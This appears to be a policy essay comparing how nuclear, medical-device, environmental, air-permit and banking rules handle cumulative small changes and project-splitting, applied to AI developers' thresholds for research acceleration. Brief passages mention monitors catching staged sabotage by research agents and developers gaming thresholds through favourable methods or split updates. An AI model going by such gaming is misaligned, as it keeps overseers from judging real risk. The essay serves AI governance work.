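Every US nuclear plant has a safety analysis report that describes the plant and shows how it would withstand accidents. Under the federal rule 10 CFR 50.59, the operator may change the plant or its procedures without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), unless the change affects certain conditions of the licence or meets any of eight criteria. The criteria include a more than minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident, and the possibility of a new type of accident. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* gives the text of the rule in force in July 2026.

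Until 1999, the rule was stricter, and an operator needed approval for any change that might make an accident even slightly more likely. In principle, this meant that small increases could not add up without approval. But operators had to prove that a change could cause no increase, even when they had no reason to expect one, as the NRC (1998) explained when it proposed the current wording.

The rule compares each change with the safety report "as updated". The NRC explained in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) that operators must judge changes against the existing plant, not as the report described it when the plant was first licensed. They must also account for relevant changes made since the report was last updated. The baseline can therefore move with every change.

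For radiation doses, the NRC limits the drift by making the permitted steps smaller as a plant approaches the legal limit. An increase is minimal if it uses up no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated dose and the limit. The table shows what would happen if the operator took the largest permitted step every time. It starts with a calculated dose of 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the thyroid of someone at the plant's boundary, against a limit of 300 rem.

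| Number of changes made | Calculated dose (rem) | Largest increase allowed next (rem) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25 | 27.5 |
| 1 | 52.5 | 24.8 |
| 5 | 138 | 16.2 |
| 10 | 204 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 267 | 3.3 |

The dose can never pass 300 rem this way, but it can rise eightfold in ten steps without the NRC approving any of them. For some accidents, the NRC also sets a lower fixed limit, such as 75 rem for an accident while handling fuel.

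Even below that ceiling, whether an increase needs approval depends on how it is divided. In one of the NRC's examples, a single change that raises the dose from a fuel-handling accident from 25 to 65 rem needs approval, because the 40 rem increase exceeds the permitted 27.5. But two unrelated changes of 20 rem each would not need approval, since the operator may still add as much as 25.5 rem once the dose has reached 45.

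The limit on accident frequency is looser. In a final draft of its guidance for operators, the industry group NEI (2000) treated a calculated increase of up to 10% as minimal. Eight such increases would more than double the frequency (1.1 to the eighth power is 2.14). A change also must not move an accident into a more frequent category, but the categories are broad. One covers events expected about once in a plant's lifetime, and the next covers events expected about once a year.

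In 1998 the NRC wrote that it was concerned about the cumulative effect of minimal increases, and it proposed that operators report how each change affected the likelihood and consequences of accidents. Operators objected that they would have to put numbers on increases they had judged only in words. The NRC agreed that the burden was not justified and dropped the proposal. Operators still have to send the NRC a brief description of their changes at least every 24 months. Their updated safety reports show the latest calculated doses, but nobody has to calculate how much a series of changes judged only in words has added to the likelihood of an accident.

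A rolling baseline also fails if it doesn't describe what people are doing. According to the NRC (1997), it emerged in 1995 that Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Connecticut, had been refuelled in ways that its safety report did not allow for. The problem was a mismatch between the plant's documents and its practice, not a build-up of minimal changes. A developer could have the same problem if its latest risk report still described human review of research agents' work after staff had stopped reviewing it.

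The rule's criterion on methods is the most useful part for AI. An operator generally needs approval to change how it calculates safety, unless the new results are essentially the same or more cautious, or the NRC has already approved the new method for that purpose. Without this requirement, an operator could adopt a more favourable calculation and then use it to show that a change in the plant was harmless. For example, an operator needs approval to stop allowing for instrument errors, because doing so would make the plant look safer when it hadn't changed.

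AI developers have no such rule, although their results can depend heavily on the method. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable methods of analysis. A developer could promise to publish results from both the old and new methods whenever it changes its capabilities index or the wording of its threshold. It could also let an outside evaluator decide whether to accept a new method that makes the acceleration look smaller.

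The NRC may soon loosen this control. Its proposed rule of July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let operators make some changes to their methods without approval if they had an NRC-approved programme for checking their models. It would also let them use estimates of core damage frequency, or how often an accident would damage the reactor's core, to show that an increase was minimal. The proposal was still pending in late October, when the NRC finalised a different rule (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Core damage frequency would at least give very different changes a common unit, making them easier to add up.

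### Medical devices and their ancestors

Most medium-risk medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process. The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. If the manufacturer later changes its device, it needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change to the intended use.

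The FDA's 2017 guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device*, tells manufacturers to compare a changed device with the version the FDA most recently cleared, and to consider the combined effect of all the changes since then. Anthropic's 2025 policy used a similar baseline, the last comprehensively assessed model.

Suppose a manufacturer lengthens a 100-centimetre catheter by 2% at a time, and an increase of 10% requires a new clearance. The fifth change brings the length to 110.4 centimetres, so the manufacturer has to apply. Once the FDA clears that version, it becomes the new baseline. After five rounds of this, the catheter is 164 centimetres long and the FDA has reviewed it five times, but the manufacturer has never had to show that this version is equivalent to the original.

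The best-known example of this drift is the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its chain of predicates back through 95 devices and more than five decades. Surgeons had stopped using some of these devices because they failed too often. The FDA cleared the ASR XL without requiring a clinical trial, and DePuy recalled it in 2010 after data from a British registry showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years. The long chain was only part of the problem, since a clinical trial might have revealed the high failure rate however long the chain was.

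A committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that 510(k) clearance could not establish that a device was safe and effective, because regulators had never assessed most of the original predicates for safety and effectiveness. It recommended replacing the process, but the FDA kept it. In 2018 the agency said it wanted manufacturers to rely on predicates no more than ten years old. Newer predicates reflect more recent safety standards, but they are also likely to be more steps removed from the original devices.

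AI developers make a similar argument when they decide that a new model needs no separate analysis because it is not significantly more capable than one they have already analysed. To keep small increases in capability from adding up unnoticed over a series of such decisions, a developer could regularly compare its newest model with the first one in the series and check whether the original safety argument still holds.

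Software that uses AI can change much more often than a hip implant or a catheter. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve some changes in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes combined. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

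For example, the plan for a program that detects strokes on brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on new scans, provided the new version still detects at least 90% of strokes in a set of test cases. Extending the program to detect tumours would be outside the plan. The law also allows only the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan to serve as a predicate for later devices, so those changes can't move the baseline.

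Under a plan of this kind, an inadequate version can still pass if the manufacturer keeps testing new versions until one does. If each inadequate version independently has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 14 passes is 51% (1 − 0.95^14). The protocol therefore has to limit the number of attempts or require fresh test cases.

An AI developer could write a similar plan for the gains it expects between model releases. The plan might let staff run up to twice as many research agents and give the agents specified new tools, as long as monitors still catch a set share of staged sabotage attempts. A device plan mostly has to ensure that performance doesn't get worse, but in AI research the improvement itself is the source of the danger. A developer's plan would therefore also need an upper limit, such as a maximum acceleration factor, beyond which a new assessment is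 due. Someone outside the company would also have to approve the plan, as the FDA does for devices.

### Which rules work without a precise unit

| Feature | Field | Could AI developers use it with today's measurements? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure both the latest change and the total | Accounting | Yes for the total, once it is large, but small steps are hard to detect |
| Require approval for changes of method | Nuclear | Yes |
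| Limit each step to 10% of the remaining margin | Nuclear | No |
| Consider all changes since the last clearance together | Devices | Yes, as a matter of judgment |
| Keep changes under a plan from moving the baseline | Devices | Yes |
| Approve a range of changes in advance | Devices | Yes for permissions and tools, but only roughly for the pace of research |

Applying the 10% rule to AI research would require precise measurement. Suppose a developer has a threshold of 2 and an acceleration factor of 1.5. The gap is 0.5, so a single change could add at most 0.05. But METR's confidence interval for Anthropic ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody could tell whether a change had added 0.05 or several times as much. By comparison, the NRC treats a difference of about 0.1 rem as within the error of its dose calculations, and its limit for the thyroid is 300 rem. The rule also requires more precision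 as a developer gets closer to the threshold, because the permitted steps get smaller.

In February 1999, Travers told the commissioners in *Plans for Final Rule* that the NRC's staff had tried and failed to find a single number for "minimal" that would work for all accidents and malfunctions. When engineers judged a change in words rather than numbers, they could not in practice tell a "minimal" increase from a "negligible" one.

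Under the NRC's rule, an increase doesn't count if it is too small or too uncertain for anyone to conclude that it happened. If the same rule applied to AI research, nearly every release would be exempt, because an 8% gain is well within the margin of error. For the total, a developer could do the opposite and treat its threshold as crossed once the upper end of the measured range reaches it. If the upper end were always about 1.5 times the central estimate, as it was in METR's study, a threshold of 2 would count as crossed at a central estimate of roughly 1.3. A developer that found this too early would have a reason to measure its research more precisely.

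## Rules in other fields against splitting one project into parts

Accounting, nuclear and device rules track changes to a single set of accounts, plant or device, so it is clear which changes to add together. In other fields, regulators first have to decide whether several pieces of work are one project. If they judge each piece alone, someone can use segmentation, which means dividing a large project into parts that each fall below a regulatory limit.

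### A road and its timber sales

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of what they build or approve. An agency usually starts with a short assessment and has to write a much longer impact statement if the effects could be significant. The law doesn't forbid harmful projects, but impact statements can take years, so agencies and companies have a reason to avoid them.

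Under rules issued in 1978 and reprinted in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Terminology and Index* (2010), an agency could not avoid finding an action significant by "breaking it down into small component parts". Agencies had to study "connected actions" together. Actions were connected if one automatically triggered another, if one could not go ahead without another, or if they were interdependent parts of a larger action that justified them. Even when a project had no connected actions, agencies had to consider its cumulative impact, meaning its effect when added to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever was responsible for them.

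The Forest Service wanted to build a road into a roadless part of an Idaho forest so that it could sell the timber there. It assessed the road without the timber sales, then assessed each sale separately, and found no significant environmental impact each time. In *Thomas v. Peterson*, Judge Sneed (1985), writing for a federal appeals court, ruled that the agency had to study the road and the sales together. The agency had approved two of the sales within 17 months of approving the road, which undercut a lower court's view that studying them together would require "needless speculation".

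According to a summary of *Thomas v. Peterson* by AASHTO, the association of US state highway officials, the court found that the timber sales could not proceed without the road and that "the road would not be built but for the contemplated timber sales". The court also cited a letter in which a Forest Service official had said that the next sales depended on the road. Hapke (1985) described the case as the first in which an appeals court interpreted the rules on connected actions and cumulative effects.

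### Four upgrades to one pipeline

Few projects depend on each other as completely as the road and the timber sales. Between 2010 and 2013, Tennessee Gas upgraded nearly 200 miles of pipeline in four projects, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) reviewed each one separately. Opponents said the four projects had cleared 628 acres of forest, including 265 acres for the third.

Judge Edwards (2014), in *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, held that FERC should have considered all four of a company's pipeline projects when it reviewed the third. The court looked at whether each section had a logical end point, whether it would be useful without the others, and whether the projects overlapped in time. FERC argued that the projects were separate because each had its own customers. But the company had to find customers for any capacity it added,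 so by that reasoning it could have divided the pipeline into hundred-yard sections and treated each one as a separate project.

The first project laid about 130 miles of new pipe and added enough capacity to carry 350,000 dekatherms of gas a day. The third added 636,000 with only 40 miles of pipe, nearly six times as much per mile, because the earlier work had made further expansion cheap. AI research has the same problem when a new tool gets most of its value from the models already in use.

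Tennessee Gas said it had not known at the start that it was beginning a series. Edwards accepted that this might be true, but wrote that what mattered was that FERC could see the connections by the time it reviewed the third project. He added that if the first project had been in service for ten years by then, the timing would have supported separate reviews.

The same court allowed separate reviews in a later case, *City of Boston Delegation v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (Srinivasan, 2018). Another company, Algonquin, had planned three upgrades, but it applied for the second seven months after FERC approved the first and had not yet applied for the third. The projects also had largely different customers and did not depend on one another. After the first review, the second project's planned capacity fell by nearly 40% and the amount of pipe it would replace fell by 88%, so a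 joint review based on the original plans would have greatly overstated that project's impact. Srinivasan added that later reviews could consider the combined effects once the plans were clearer.

That is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it lets a company influence what a review covers by choosing when to apply. *Timing Is Almost Everything* describes a case in which FERC refused a joint review partly because it had approved one project nearly a year before the company proposed the next. Two other projects were not yet fully defined proposals.

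### How the US rules narrowed in 2025

The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office responsible for the 1978 rules, withdrew them effective April 11, 2025, in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025). According to the law firm Pillsbury, the council concluded that it had no authority to bind other agencies, whose own procedures are now the main framework.

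In May 2025, the Supreme Court also limited how much agencies have to study. Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) describes the case, which concerned an 88-mile railway in the Uinta Basin. An appeals court had faulted the regulator for leaving out effects of the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that the regulator did not have to consider projects separate in time or place from the railway, and that courts owe agencies substantial deference on such questions.

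Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven Counties Opinion* (2025) criticises the ruling as based more on policy than on the text of the law, but notes an exception for projects that are "interrelated and close in time and place", which may still count as a single project. The Forest Service would therefore probably still have to study its road and its timber sales together, because it controlled both. *NEPA's Shrinking Horizon* adds that agencies may still choose to study wider effects.

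Opponents of a project have always had to show that the agency acted unreasonably, but this is now harder. In the pipeline case, Edwards faulted FERC for not showing that the four projects were separable. Judge Walker (2025) began a September opinion on a power plant by quoting the word "Deference", the Supreme Court's summary of how judges should review these studies.

### Small peat bogs in Ireland

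European Union law let member states set size thresholds below which some kinds of project needed no environmental assessment. Ireland set its threshold for peat extraction at 50 hectares. Developers could therefore extract peat from ten adjoining 45-hectare sites, 450 hectares in total, without any assessment. The Irish Times' *Tougher laws to follow ruling on environment* reports the European Commission's complaint that Ireland's thresholds were so high that they undermined the purpose of the law.

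In 1999, the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland in *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96). It reasoned that if a country ignores cumulative effects, all projects of a certain type may escape assessment even though together they are likely to do significant damage. The Court did not require that the projects share an owner or plan, or that anyone had split a project deliberately. A threshold for research automation that applies to each model separately also ignores cumulative effects.

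Ireland lowered its thresholds for peat and forestry in 2001, according to the UN's food agency, FAO. But in June 2026 the Commission decided to take the country to court again, the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over peat-cutting* (2026) reports. The Commission said significant peat cutting was continuing without assessment, especially on sites below 50 hectares, and that local authorities were not enforcing the law.

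### Changes at a factory

A large US factory or power station needs a federal air-pollution permit if it makes a change that significantly increases its emissions. The permit usually requires modern pollution controls. For nitrogen oxides, an increase of 40 tons a year is significant. The owner first calculates the increase from the project. If that is significant, the owner adds the plant's other recent increases and subtracts its decreases, going back five years before construction starts. The project needs a permit only if the net increase is also significant.

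The five-year total helps owners who have already cut emissions, but it doesn't catch a series of small increases. Suppose a project adds 60 tons a year, but the owner closed a boiler two years ago that emitted 35. The net increase is 25 tons, which is below the 40-ton threshold, so the project doesn't need a permit. But if the owner carries out three projects that add 30 tons each, emissions rise by 90 tons and nobody has to calculate the total, because no single project reaches 40.

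To catch those, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) combines changes that are "substantially related", technically or economically, into one project. For example, a larger burner might be useless until the plant also enlarges its fuel supply. Under an interpretation that it issued in 2009 and put into effect in 2018, the EPA presumes that changes three or more years apart are separate. It doesn't presume that changes closer together are one project.

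### Cash deposits just below the limit

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and must add up the transactions they know a customer has made on the same business day. If someone deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $6,000 at another in the afternoon, a bank that knows about both must report $12,000. Someone who deposits $9,000 on each of five days has deposited $45,000 without exceeding the threshold on any day.

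Because a one-day window is easy to avoid, the law makes it a separate offence, called structuring, to divide transactions in order to avoid the report. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 in takings every day commits no crime unless the purpose is to avoid a report, which can carry up to five years in prison even if the money came from honest work. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors also had to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove the intent to avoid a report.

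Repeated deposits just below the limit can be evidence of intent, but they can also mislead. Civil forfeiture law allowed the government to seize money without convicting anyone, and a Treasury inspector general found in 2017 that most of the structuring seizures it sampled involved legally earned money.

| Rule | Time window | What connects the pieces | Does intent matter? | Who has to show it? |
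| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US environmental review | No fixed period, but overlap matters | Dependence on one another, and closeness in time and place | No | Opponents, who must show that the agency's choice was unreasonable |
| EU environmental review | None | Combined effect | No | The Commission, when it sues a member state |
| Air permits: what counts as one project | Presumed separate after three years | A technical or economic link | No | The owner decides first, and the regulator must prove a violation |
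| Air permits: net emissions | About five years | The same plant | No | The owner calculates the total |
| Cash reports | One business day | The same customer | No | The bank, using what it knows |
| Structuring | None | A plan to avoid the report | Yes | Prosecutors, beyond reasonable doubt |

### Six changes at one AI developer

Suppose an AI developer releases four model updates and two agent tools in six months. Its policy requires a full safety assessment when a project speeds up the developer's research by 20%, but doesn't define a project. The "linked changes" column counts only the changes built on Tool 1 or on one another.

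| Month | Change | Gain from this change | Total for linked changes | Total for all changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | Update A, a general improvement | 7% | 0 | 7% |
| February | Tool 1, which lets agents run experiments | 5% | 5% | 12% |
| March | Update B, trained to use Tool 1 | 9% | 14% | 22% |
| April | Update C, mainly for customers | 2% | 14% | 25% |
| May | Tool 2, which uses Tool 1 to coordinate many agents | 9% | 25% | 36% |
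| June | Update D, trained on records of work done with Tool 2 | 8% | 35% | 47% |

If each of the six changes is judged separately, as under the banks' one-day rule, none makes an assessment due. The test from *Thomas* might combine only Tool 1 and Update B, if the developer would not have built either without the other. Together they add 14%, which is still too little. A looser test like the one for air permits could combine all four linked changes and make an assessment due in May. If the developer counts every change, as the Irish ruling suggests, the assessment is due in March.

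The looser test would cause the most arguments. The developer could say that Tool 1 also works with older models, and that customers would want Update D even without Tool 2. Both statements could be true, just as Tennessee Gas had sold the added capacity from each pipeline project under separate contracts. Almost every model update is useful without the next one, so a test of independent usefulness would exempt most updates.

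It also doesn't matter to a safety team whether the changes are linked, because a 7% gain from the unrelated Update A leaves the team with as little extra time as a 7% gain from a linked change. For research automation, the developer should therefore count every change. The links are more useful for deciding what to restrict afterwards, since withdrawing Tool 1 would also disable Tool 2.

If a policy allows exclusions, the developer should have to justify them, because it has the design documents and usage records. For instance, it could exclude Update C by showing that its researchers don't use it. An outside evaluator would need access to the same records to prove that they do.

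The time window matters as much as the test of connection. If the developer counted all changes but looked back only two months, its highest total would be 18%, in May and June, and no assessment would be due. With a three-month window, it could avoid an assessment by shipping one change every two months. This would slow research if its researchers also waited to use each change, but if they used each one as soon as it worked, only customers would have to wait. The developer should therefore date each change from its first use inside the company.

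Tennessee Gas said it did not know it had begun a series, and an AI developer may not know either, so an assessment should be due whether or not anyone meant to avoid it. A separate penalty for deliberate splitting would still be useful. Suppose a manager writes that the team should divide an update in two to stay below 20%. If the only consequence of discovery is the assessment that was due anyway, the manager has little reason not to try.

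### Disputes and delay

Courts are too slow to settle these questions for AI. In *Thomas*, the appeals court ruled four years after the Forest Service's decision about the road. In the pipeline case, several of the upgrades were already complete, so Judge Brown objected in a separate opinion to deciding whether FERC had improperly divided the project. Brown thought the ruling could by then lead only to a more thorough study of the upgrades' combined effects. An AI developer might replace its models several times during a dispute of that length, so someone with access to its records would have to decide such questions within days or weeks.

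Assessing changes together can save time, though it can also add time. If a full assessment takes six weeks and the developer can do only one at a time, assessing all six changes separately would take 36 weeks, longer than the six months over which it ships them. A single assessment in March could cover the first three changes, and the next would be due in June, when the last three together add another 20% (1.02 × 1.09 × 1.08 = 1.20).

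Assessing all six changes in January would cause the problem the court saw in Algonquin's case. If Tool 2 failed and the developer cancelled it and Update D, the real total would be 25% instead of the planned 47%. The developer can avoid this by counting a change only after its staff start using it, and keeping a separate forecast of planned changes to decide when to start work on safeguards that take a long time to put in place.
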